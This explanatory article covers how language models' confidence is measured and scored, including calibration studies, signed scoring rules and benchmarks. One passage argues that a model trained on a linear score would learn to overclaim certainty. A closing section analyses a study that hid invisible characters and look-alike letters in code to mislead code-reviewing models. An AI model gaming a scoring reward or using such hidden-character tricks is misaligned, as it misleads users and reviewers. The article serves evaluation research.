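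These errors are larger than one should expect on everyday questions, because the exam's organisers admitted only questions that leading models of the time had failed. Some of the official answers are also wrong, so a model that confidently gives the correct answer can be marked as confidently wrong.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave one flagship model from each of six companies a folder of invented financial documents and asked questions that required linking facts from several of them. The models had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files they had relied on. Their accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 89.4% when the folder held only the relevant documents, and from 67.5% to 80.5% when irrelevant documents were mixed in. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so the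 scores give a reviewer little help in finding the mistakes.

Sánchez also ran a simpler test, in which models read values off images of charts and tables. It shows how much average confidence depends on the model:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
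| Grok-4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally accurate, but their confidence differed by almost nine points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least accurate and stated nearly the highest confidence. It got 16 of 102 items wrong, and its confidence on those 16 must have averaged at least about 86%, the figure if it gave 100% on every right answer. The items are variants of only 34 questions, so a few misread charts could account for many of its errors.

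*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing whether six leading models could judge a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The models' average confidence differed widely and consistently, so a confidence score mostly indicated which model had produced it.

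That task was unusual, and stated confidence tracks correctness better on others. On the four-option questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score. Its stated confidence varied widely and was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, though the model was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, and its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

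Overconfidence is still severe at the edge of what models can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its mean estimate was 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, only slightly better than the 0.357 it would have scored by stating 61.7% for every conjecture.

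These are forecasts of success made before the attempt, and failing to prove a conjecture is not the same as giving a wrong answer. The selection also makes the result look worse, since a model that picks the problems it rates highest will tend to pick ones it has overrated. But selection alone can't explain an estimate six times too high.

Models can also express doubt by declining to answer, which prevents some errors that would otherwise receive a confidence score. How often they decline can change between versions of the same model. Anthropic reported in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

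### Confidence that adds up to more than 100%

Asking a model about rival answers can reveal that its stated confidence is too high, which a single number can't show. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know when someone called Kang Ji-hwan was born. The model might give 60% confidence to the claim that the year was 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to 1990. These add up to 120%, even though at most one of the claims can be true.

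The excess can be much bigger. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues added up the confidence that models gave to all four options of a question. The average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin call the cause suggestibility, meaning that when a model has little knowledge of a topic, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it. They tested this on 1,000 trivia questions with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, using P(True) as the score. The total confidence across the answers to a question was higher on average for questions the model got wrong, even though many individual wrong answers got a confidence near zero. If the model had simply been assigning high confidence to its mistakes, the totals should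 have been similar for questions it got right and wrong.

The correction is to divide the confidence in the answer by the total:

normalised confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σₖ wₖcₖ)

Here c₀ is the model's confidence in its answer, and each cₖ is its confidence in a distractor it generated. The researchers ask about each claim in a separate prompt, because a model that sees all the claims together can use arithmetic to make the numbers add up to 100%. The weight wₖ is low for a distractor that repeats another one or doesn't really contradict the answer.

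Suppose a model gives its answer a confidence of 0.9 and two alternatives 0.8 and 0.7, all with full weight. These add up to 2.4, so the normalised confidence is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375. If the alternatives get only 0.04 and 0.02, the total is 0.96. The formula then divides by 1, because the "max" keeps it from ever raising a score, and the confidence stays at 0.9. The method therefore lowers confidence when a model gives high scores to several competing answers, but not when it gives a high score to one wrong answer and low scores to the rest.

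On the trivia questions, normalising reduced Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised its AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. Averaging the normalised confidence with the share of repeated samples that agreed with the answer, a combination called DINCo, brought ECE down to 0.097 and AUROC up to 0.879. Without the weights, normalising alone raised ECE to 0.358, because rewordings of an answer counted as competing answers.

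The results for models' stated confidence are less encouraging. On SimpleQA, top-K prompting had an ECE of 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and normalised stated confidence lowered these to 0.213 and 0.208. But AUROC was about 0.6 with either method, so normalising made the numbers less inflated without making them much more useful for identifying wrong answers.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities on the same questions

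Early studies disagreed about whether asking a model for its confidence was better than using its token probabilities. As Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recount, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty. Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared the two measures directly and found that they correlated only moderately, even in GPT-4, where the correlation was strongest.

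The table uses Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results on more recent models to compare the probability of the whole answer with the confidence that the model stated under top-K prompting. The first four rows are for TriviaQA and the last two are for SimpleQA.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.149 | 0.341 | 0.819 | 0.604 |
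| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.104 | 0.538 | 0.774 | 0.596 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.146 | 0.764 | 0.678 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.790 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.338 | 0.800 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.098 | 0.535 | 0.773 | 0.566 |

Token probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones in every model, though only slightly in Gemma. But stated confidence was clearly better calibrated in Llama, and the two were about equally calibrated in Gemma. Ties probably explain part of the difference in ranking, since a model that states 95 or 100 for most answers gives many of them the same score, while token probabilities almost never tie.

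Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a lower ECE on MMLU for token probabilities than for stated percentages in all six models. For the larger Qwen3 model, the ECE was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.68 for stated percentages. However, the comparison is biased against stated percentages, because the researchers asked for a percentage on each option separately, while the token probabilities for the four options cannot add up to more than 100%. Since only one option in four is right, a model that stated 90% for every option would get an ECE of 0.65.

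The training that turns a base model into an assistant has also made token probabilities less well calibrated. In the same six models, that training and the chat format together raised the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.06 to 0.22. The probability of a whole answer is a good confidence score only when there is one standard way to phrase the answer, so the advantage in the table applies to names, dates and other short replies.

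Outside researchers can't run this comparison on OpenAI's and Google's newest reasoning models because those models don't return token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested only commercial models and leave the comparison to future work.

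## How can a confidence score fall below zero?

A probability can't be negative, so a "confidence" of −0.97 must be the logarithm of a probability, a difference between two quantities, or a score that combines the model's confidence with whether its answer was right.

| Kind of number | Example | Needs the answer key? | What a negative value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Log probability of the chosen answer | No | The probability is below 100% |
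| Difference | Correct option's logit minus the chosen option's | Yes | The model preferred a wrong answer |
| Mark | Minus the stated confidence | Yes | The answer was wrong |

A confidence score can be negative simply because it is the logarithm of a probability. The logarithm of any number between 0 and 1 is negative, so an answer with a probability of 97% has a log probability of −0.03 and one with 55% has −0.60, whether or not the answers are right.

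Differences include the gap of −4 between two logits in the earlier four-option example. They also include changes in confidence. If a typo lowers a model's confidence from 90% to 85%, the change is −5 points, although both figures are ordinary probabilities. (This kind of difference doesn't need the answer key.)

Marks cause the most confusion, because people often report them under names that contain the word "confidence".

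### Two wrong answers, four ways to mark them

Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, one with a confidence of 97% and the other with 55%. Four common ways of marking them give very different results:

| Scoring method | Wrong at 97% | Wrong at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score: plus or minus the confidence | −0.97 | −0.55 |
| Squared error, as in the Brier score | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic score | −3.51 | −0.80 |
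| Fixed penalty | −1 | −1 |

The linear score equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. The squared error is a penalty, so it is zero or higher, and lower is better. A researcher who wants higher scores to be better can put a minus sign in front of it, which turns any nonzero error into a negative score.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true. For the first answer, that probability is the remaining 3%, so the score is log 0.03, or −3.51. If there are several other options, the correct one may have got only part of that 3%, and scoring its probability alone would give an even lower score.

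A fixed penalty ignores confidence. It is −1 here and would be −100 if the marks were percentages.

The methods also differ in how much more they penalize the confident error. Its penalty is 1.8 times that of the less confident error under the linear score, 3.1 times under squared error and 4.4 times under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty has no limit. A wrong answer at 99.99% confidence gets −9.2, and one at 100% gets minus infinity, whereas the squared error can't exceed 1.

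### Plus or minus the confidence

The linear score is older than today's language models. In the mid-2000s, the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a European series of contests for search and question-answering systems, asked systems to attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. Its K1 measure adds up the confidence of the right answers, subtracts the confidence of the wrong ones and divides by the number of questions:

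K1 = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢcᵢ, where sᵢ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one

K1 therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a system that gives every answer a confidence of zero gets zero.

The related K measure is for questions with several correct answers. For each question, it divides the signed sum by the number of known answers or the number of answers given, whichever is larger, then averages the results over all questions. If a question has four known answers and a system gives two of them with 0.9 confidence each and a wrong one with 0.8, it gets (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.25. Both missing and wrong answers lower the mark.

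De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used the same idea in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They had versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B judge streams of 100 factual claims as supported or refuted, and scored the same judgments with the linear and the logarithmic formulas. In the main setting, where accepting a claim brought up similar ones, the baseline version averaged +7.38 per stream on the linear score and −128.77 on the logarithmic one.

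The linear total is slightly positive because the model was right slightly more than half the time. The logarithmic total can't be positive, because its best possible value is zero, so only its size is informative. A model that gave both labels 50% every time would get 100 × log 0.5, or about −69. The baseline did much worse than that, so its confidence lowered its logarithmic score, even though its linear score was better than a coin toss would get.

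Some papers call the linear score "confidence-weighted accuracy". Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) used it in *Certainly Uncertain* to score models that answer questions about images. Many of the questions could not be answered from the image. Their confidence score was a version of P(True), with "yes" in place of "True". Partly correct answers earned half of the confidence score.

Other papers use the name "confidence-weighted accuracy" for scores that can't be negative. Martin-Maroto and colleagues divide the total confidence in right answers by the total confidence in all answers, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, gives a right answer a score equal to its confidence and a wrong answer zero. The earlier model, which answered ten questions at 90% confidence and got seven right, scores 0.36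 by the formula of Chandu and colleagues, 0.70 by that of Martin-Maroto and colleagues and 0.63 by that of Burns. With three right, it would score −0.36, 0.30 and 0.27.

### Why the linear score rewards overclaiming

The linear score seems to encourage caution, since a wrong answer costs more when the confidence is higher. But a right answer also earns more. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model reports a confidence of c, the expected mark is

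q × c − (1 − q) × c = (2q − 1)c

The expected mark is highest at c = 1 when q is above one half, because 2q − 1 is then positive, and at c = 0 when q is below one half. So the best strategy, as with the unsquared penalty described earlier, is to claim certainty about anything more likely right than wrong and report zero for everything else.

Suppose the true chance is 60%. An honest report of 60% has an expected mark of 0.12, and a report of 100% has 0.20. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, reverses this, with an expected penalty of 0.24 for the honest report and 0.40 for the claim of certainty. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its expected value is

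q log c + (1 − q) log(1 − c)

which is highest where q/c = (1 − q)/(1 − c), and that holds only at c = q.

This matters mainly if a developer uses the linear score as a training target, because a model that has never been trained on the score has had no chance to exploit the formula. Chandu and colleagues suggest exploring their metric as a reward in training. A model that learned to maximise it would report only 0% or 100% confidence, and it would report 100% for many of its wrong answers.

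### A signed score with a threshold

Some systems accept an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, designed a signed score for this setting, confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA). It drops all answers below the threshold τ and gives each of the others a weight that rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence:

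CWSA(τ) = average of sᵢ × (cᵢ − τ) / (1 − τ), over answers with cᵢ ≥ τ

Here sᵢ is again +1 or −1. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer at 97% confidence scores −0.94 and one at 55% scores −0.10. CWSA therefore leaves a wider gap between the two errors than the plain linear score does.

The researchers tested CWSA on two image classifiers and on simulated models with known flaws. One simulated model guessed at random among three classes and gave each guess a random confidence score. Its CWSA was −0.11 at a threshold of 0.5 and rose to −0.03 at 0.9. This rise is probably an artefact, because random guesses should average about −0.17 at every threshold under the published formula. The reported values shrink along with the share of answers accepted, which suggests that the software divided by the total number of answers instead of the number accepted.

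Comparing two other simulated models shows the overclaiming problem. The "calibrated" model was usually less confident when it was wrong, while the "overconfident" model gave every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%.

| | "Calibrated" model | "Overconfident" model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers, threshold 0.95 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.007 |
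| CWSA, threshold 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.797 |
| CWSA, threshold 0.9 | 0.320 | 0.494 |

The first model's confidence is far more useful, because raising the threshold removes most of its errors. Yet the second model has the higher CWSA at six of the seven thresholds in Shahnazari and colleagues' table. Both models are right about 94% of the time, so the extra credit the second model gets for high confidence on right answers outweighs the extra penalties on its few wrong ones.

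The models' names are also misleading. By ECE, the "overconfident" model is almost perfectly calibrated, since its confidence is about 95% and it is right 94% of the time, and the "calibrated" one is underconfident. The second model lacks discrimination. CWSA doesn't detect this, although Shahnazari and colleagues present it as a measure that detects overconfidence where older ones fail.

### Penalties that make guessing a bad bet

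Another kind of score that can fall below zero ignores confidence and lets the model decline to answer. Under ordinary accuracy, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Burns credits Kalai and colleagues (2025) with arguing that this scoring helps explain why language models keep making things up, and with proposing to subtract marks for errors.

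The right size for the penalty follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected mark for giving it is

q − λ(1 − q)

This is above zero only when q > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the examiner sets λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

λ = t / (1 − t)

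A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. The model doesn't report a number, so it can't gain by overstating its confidence, but the score also can't distinguish a wild guess from a firmly held misconception.

The best-known benchmark of this type is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original set of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models had no search tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if they were confident. The score is

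100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

so it runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8, and got 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 got 39% right but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions, so it scored roughly −10. A negative score here means only that wrong answers outnumbered right ones, and doesn't measure how sure the model was of any of them.

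Jackson and colleagues point out that, under this formula, a program that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth at launch. The real models all attempted at least 42% of the questions.

The instructions also don't quite match the marking. With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, but a model told to answer only when "confident" may reasonably decline below 80% or 90%. It would then lose an average of 0.2 marks on each question it declined with a 60% chance of being right.

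Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at the top with a score of 67. The model answered 79% of the questions correctly, on a set that the company made harder in October 2026 by removing questions that most models could answer. The gap between 79 and 67 means that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get fully right. On the rest, it gave a partial answer or admitted that it didn't know.

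Other models are much better at declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon answered wrongly on only 4% of the questions they didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third at 8%. A low rate shows that a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, and even a model that can answer very few questions can have one.

### Marking the whole spread of probability

A fixed penalty looks only at the reply the model gave. Burns proposed a signed score that also uses the probability of every other reply, including "I don't know". In its basic form, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

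DCS = (p_correct − p_wrong) × (1 − p_idk)

where p_wrong is the total probability of all the wrong options and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The score is 1 for certainty in the right answer, −1 for certainty in wrong ones and 0 for certain abstention. Burns also allows different weights for the right and wrong parts, which move the point at which answering pays in the same way as the penalty λ.

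Burns compares two models that would have the same accuracy, since both give the correct option a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores +0.12.

Burns then tested six models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On six of the benchmarks, every model's average score was negative. The highest average was 0.19, for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 67.8%. Burns reads the negative scores as a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

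The number of options suggests that negative scores could come from uncertainty rather than confidence in a wrong answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options, with nothing on "I don't know", gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. With ten options it gets −0.8, and with two it gets zero. The six benchmarks with only negative scores usually offer four or more options, and MMLU-Pro, which has ten, produced some of the lowest scores. On COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which offer two options, all the scores were between −0.001 and 0.102.

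A model that is unsure and fails to abstain can thus get a negative DCS without making a confident error, and even when its answer is right. In another of Burns's examples, the correct option has the highest probability, 26%, but the wrong options total 73%, so the score is −0.47.

Changing the formula can also change the result for the same model on the same questions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral 7B averaged −0.34 on DCS. When Burns instead gave +1, 0 or −1 according to the model's most probable reply, the model's average was 0.001. Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0% on COPA but a slightly positive DCS, 0.03. Each question had only one wrong option, so this could happen only if the model often gave "I don't know" the highest probability and ranked the right option above the wrong one.

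DCS isn't a proper scoring rule, and Burns doesn't want it to be. Burns argues that a factual question has one fixed answer, so asking how often each option is correct is meaningless, and a score should instead reward abstaining over confident errors. But a person who relies on the model doesn't know the fixed answer and needs calibrated confidence, which DCS doesn't reward.

### Are signed scores worth having?

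The main argument for them is that confident errors do more harm. De Lima and colleagues chose their two formulas for this reason, citing earlier work on the reliability of information.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues give another reason to care most about the top of the confidence scale. When a model's confidence is 55% and its accuracy is 50%, it makes about a tenth more errors than its confidence implies. When its confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 90%, it makes twice as many errors as its confidence implies. ECE counts the two gaps as equal because both are five percentage points.

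These are good reasons to take confidence into account, but the Brier and logarithmic scores already do so without rewarding a model for overstating its confidence. A signed score adds a meaningful zero. If abstaining scores zero, a score below zero means that the user would have been better off without the model's answers.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. On an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. But GPT-5.5 also answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, so its net score was 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26.

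However, whether a given set of answers scores above or below zero depends on the penalty the examiner chooses for wrong answers. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, GPT-5.5's answers score 57 − 3 × 37 = −54 instead of +20. At a penalty of 9, even Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong, scores about −29. A model told about the harsher penalty might decline more questions and do better.

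The more serious objection is that a signed score puts several quantities into one number. The average linear score is

accuracy × (mean confidence when right) − error rate × (mean confidence when wrong)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, so its average score is 0.54. On a second test, the average drops to 0.36. Its accuracy may have fallen to 70% while its confidence stayed at 90%, making it overconfident by 20 points, or its confidence may have fallen to 60% while its accuracy stayed at 80%, making it underconfident by 20 points. These problems need opposite remedies, and a developer can't tell from the score which one to use.

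The same ambiguity affects published results. In tests by Chandu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored −1.01 on a scale from −100 to 100, with an accuracy of 44.7%, on questions that were difficult because of a lack of information. If we ignore partial credit, that score could come from about 10% confidence in every answer, or from 100% confidence in right answers and 83% in wrong ones. The researchers say that signed scores so far below accuracy could mean too much confidence in wrong answers or too little in right ones. On the same questions, Qwen-VL-Chat was right more often than LLaVA-1.6-7B (64% against 53%), but its signed score was less than half as high (11.9 against 26.6).

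Publishing the parts next to the total solves this problem. For a linear score, the parts are accuracy, mean confidence when right and mean confidence when wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) does something similar in its overall ranking of models, which uses accuracy (weighted 10%) and avoidance of wrong answers (weighted 5%) from AA-Omniscience instead of the net score.

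## Why did GPT-4o score -19% on code with invisible changes?

A 2025 study by Wen, Zhu and Chen of how language models read tampered code reports a confidence of −19.08% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o got every question about code with invisible changes wrong. For a model with no right answers, the scoring formula ignores how confident it was in its wrong answers and subtracts 100 from its average confidence on unaltered code, which was 80.92% for GPT-4o.

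### The experiment

Wen, Zhu and Chen tested whether changes that people can't see would mislead a model that reviews code. They used 300 items from a collection of 2,644 problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each item paired a JavaScript solution with a description, and the model had to answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the two matched. Every pair matched, so the right answer was always "Yes".

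The researchers then altered the code in four ways that a person reading it on screen would not see. Reordering makes the stored order of the characters differ from the order on screen. Invisible characters take up space in the file but have no visible shape. Deletions add characters that disappear when a program displays the text. Homoglyphs replace characters with look-alikes, such as a letter from another alphabet that resembles a Latin one.

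Each type of change came in five intensities, from 20% to 100%. For look-alikes, the percentage refers only to characters that have a look-alike, so the same intensity changes fewer characters than it does for the other three types.

The models were two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023 and January 2024, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Each model received 6,000 altered prompts and 6,000 clean ones (the same 300 items, repeated). The researchers measured confidence by the log probability of the one-word reply, to avoid relying on a closed system's rating of itself.

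The table shows the published confidence score followed by accuracy, both in per cent, for the weakest and strongest version of each change.

| Condition | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | GPT-3.5, January 2024 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean code | 95 to 96 / 100 | 93 to 94 / 100 | 81 / 100 |
| Look-alikes, 20% | 77.9 / 86.7 | 75.2 / 84.0 | −17.5 / 1.0 |
| Look-alikes, 100% | 54.2 / 67.7 | 49.8 / 64.3 | −18.4 / 0.3 |
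| Invisible characters, 20% | 51.8 / 65.7 | 48.6 / 66.3 | −17.1 / 1.3 |
| Invisible characters, 100% | 29.6 / 47.7 | 37.4 / 56.7 | −18.5 / 0 |
| Reordering, 20% | 54.8 / 72.7 | 28.6 / 46.3 | −18.4 / 0.7 |
| Reordering, 100% | 3.6 / 16.3 | 8.4 / 22.0 | −17.2 / 2.3 |
| Deletions, 20% | 41.8 / 60.3 | 19.0 / 34.7 | −18.3 / 0.7 |
| Deletions, 100% | 1.7 / 15.3 | 4.6 / 11.3 | −17.5 / 1.3 |

The two GPT-3.5 models mostly got worse as the changes got heavier. GPT-4o went from perfect to almost zero at the first step and stayed there. It answered "Yes" to only 51 of its 6,000 altered prompts.

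The study also reports a correlation of about −0.65 between intensity and GPT-4o's confidence for every kind of change. This reflects a drop at the first of five steps rather than a gradual decline, since any score that drops there and then stays flat has a correlation of −0.65 with intensity. When the researchers left out the clean code, the correlations were within 0.01 of zero, and they acknowledge that heavier changes made no consistent difference to this model.

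### Where the minus sign comes from

The researchers scored each altered item against C, the model's average confidence on clean code. A right answer scored its own probability minus C, and a wrong answer scored −100. They averaged these values and added C back, which puts the result on the same scale as the clean scores:

score = C + (1/n) × Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = pᵢ − C if answer i is right and −100 if it is wrong

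Now let a be the share of answers that are right and m the mean confidence of those right answers. The right answers contribute a(m − C) to the average and the wrong ones −100(1 − a), so the formula simplifies to

score = a·m + (1 − a)(C − 100)

The study does not include this shorter form or the calculations below that use it, but they fit its figures. GPT-4o had no right answers in two conditions. The formula gives −19.08 for reordering at 40%, where the clean average was 80.92%, and −18.54 for invisible characters at 100%, where the clean average was 81.46%. Both match the published scores exactly. In the other 18 conditions, the formula implies that GPT-4o's few right answers had a mean confidence between 54% and 99%, which are possible values for a probability.

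The formula has no term for confidence in wrong answers. A "No" with a probability of 51% and a "No" with 99% both count as −100, although their Brier penalties would be 0.26 and 0.98. Wen, Zhu and Chen describe their score as one in which "confidently incorrect answers are heavily penalised", but hesitant wrong answers receive the same penalty. The plus-or-minus score from the previous section would have distinguished the two.

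The researchers attribute the negative scores to the number of wrong answers, and they list the fixed −100 as a limitation because it makes the causes of wrong answers hard to investigate. But a reader who sees only the table, whose column is headed "Conf.%", could easily mistake −19% for a measure of the model's confidence.

Comparisons between models are misleading too. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had a clean average of 95.47% in the reordering test, so it would have scored −4.53 if it had got every altered item wrong. It would then have failed as badly as GPT-4o, which scored −19.08, and the gap between their scores would come entirely from their confidence on clean code. A model with 100% confidence on clean code would score zero if it got every altered item wrong.

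GPT-4o's low average on clean code helps explain why it is the only model with negative scores. With deletions at full strength, the June 2023 model was right 15.3% of the time and scored +1.74. If its average on clean code had been as low as GPT-4o's, the same answers would have scored about −10.5.

The negative score also depends on the choice of 100 as the penalty. If a wrong answer had scored −C instead, meaning that all of the clean confidence was lost, the second term would be zero and the score would be a·m, which can't fall below zero. GPT-4o would then have scored 0% instead of −19.08%.

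### What happened to GPT-3.5's confidence

The published scores for GPT-3.5 are positive, so they look like ordinary percentages. They mix accuracy and confidence in the same way, and rearranging the formula separates the two:

m = (score + (1 − a)(100 − C)) / a

| Model and change | Published score | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, invisible characters, 100% | 29.6% | 47.7% | 66% |
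| June 2023, deletions, 100% | 1.7% | 15.3% | 36% |
| January 2024, deletions, 60% | 3.9% | 17.0% | 54% |
| January 2024, deletions, 100% | 4.6% | 11.3% | 90% |

The score of 4.6% in the last row is low because 266 of the 300 answers were wrong, not because the model had almost no confidence. The 34 answers it got right had an average probability of about 90%.

Confidence fell in many conditions, though by less than one might infer from the scores. With invisible characters at full strength, the June 2023 model scored 66 points lower than on clean code. If its confidence in right answers had stayed at the clean-code level, the loss of accuracy alone would have lowered the score by 52 points. Lower confidence accounts for the other 14 points.

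None of this shows whether GPT-4o's wrong answers were confident errors, because the formula replaced their probabilities with −100 before averaging. The researchers released their code and results, so if the files include the original probabilities, anyone could look up how sure GPT-4o was of its 5,949 wrong answers.

### How can the chosen word have a probability of 36%?

If only two replies are possible, the more probable one must have a probability of at least 50%. Yet the average probability of the June 2023 model's right answers was below 50% in four conditions: deletions at 60%, 80% and 100%, and reordering at 100%. Two features of how models produce a reply could explain this, and both may have contributed.

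One is random sampling, in which a "Yes" with a probability of 15% still comes up 15% of the time. With pᵢ as the probability of "Yes" on item i and a temperature of 1, the expected accuracy is the mean of the pᵢ, and the mean confidence of the right answers should be about

m ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ² / Σᵢ pᵢ

If every item had a 15% chance of a "Yes", about 15% of the answers would be right, each with a confidence of 15%. When the chances vary, m is higher than the accuracy, because items with a higher chance of a "Yes" produce more of the right answers. An accuracy of 15% with a mean confidence of 36% would therefore not be unusual.

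A lower temperature would make such unlikely draws rarer without changing the reported probabilities. A contributor to *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says the log probabilities OpenAI returns have never reflected temperature.

The other possible explanation is that some of the probability went to words other than "Yes" and "No". For example, "Yes" could have 36%, "No" 30%, and the openings of longer replies the rest. Developers can rule out those replies with the logit_bias setting. According to OpenAI, it adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling.

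But forcing the reply this way no longer changes the reported probability. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer noticed in March 2024 that the setting still affected which word came out but not its log probability. A post in *Logit_bias not working as expected* gives an example in which the forced reply was "B", although "The" and "Option" were more probable. GPT-4o's May 2024 version came out after the change. If Wen, Zhu and Chen used this setting to get one-word replies, some of their confidence figures could be for words the model would rarely have produced without it.

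The researchers limited replies to one word because, in preliminary runs without the limit, they had to average the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, and the results varied too much to be useful. But a one-word "No" doesn't include a reason. An unrestricted reply might have mentioned strange characters in the code, which would have helped explain GPT-4o's behaviour.

### What did GPT-4o's "No" mean?

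Wen, Zhu and Chen designed the study assuming that "No" means the model doesn't understand the code at all. This is plausible for GPT-3.5, because hidden characters break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, and heavier changes did more damage. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found the same tendency in other models, which lost more right answers when character changes added more tokens.

Difficulty reading the code poorly explains GPT-4o's result. With light use of look-alike characters, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 87% accurate, while GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model, was 1% accurate. If GPT-4o had only been struggling to read, the lightest changes should have done less harm than the heaviest.

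The researchers infer that OpenAI had added "deterministic guardrails" to GPT-4o, which detect special characters and then always produce a "No". Such a rule would explain why the type and intensity of the change made no difference.

The 51 "Yes" answers are evidence against a strict rule, though. Seven of them came from reordering at full strength, where a filter should have had the most to detect. A filter that sometimes misses could still produce this pattern, but it wouldn't be deterministic. The inference rests only on the model's replies, not on documentation or inspection of the system. Wen, Zhu and Chen write that the design can't show why GPT-4o answered "No", but they also conclude that the model can detect special characters with very high accuracy.

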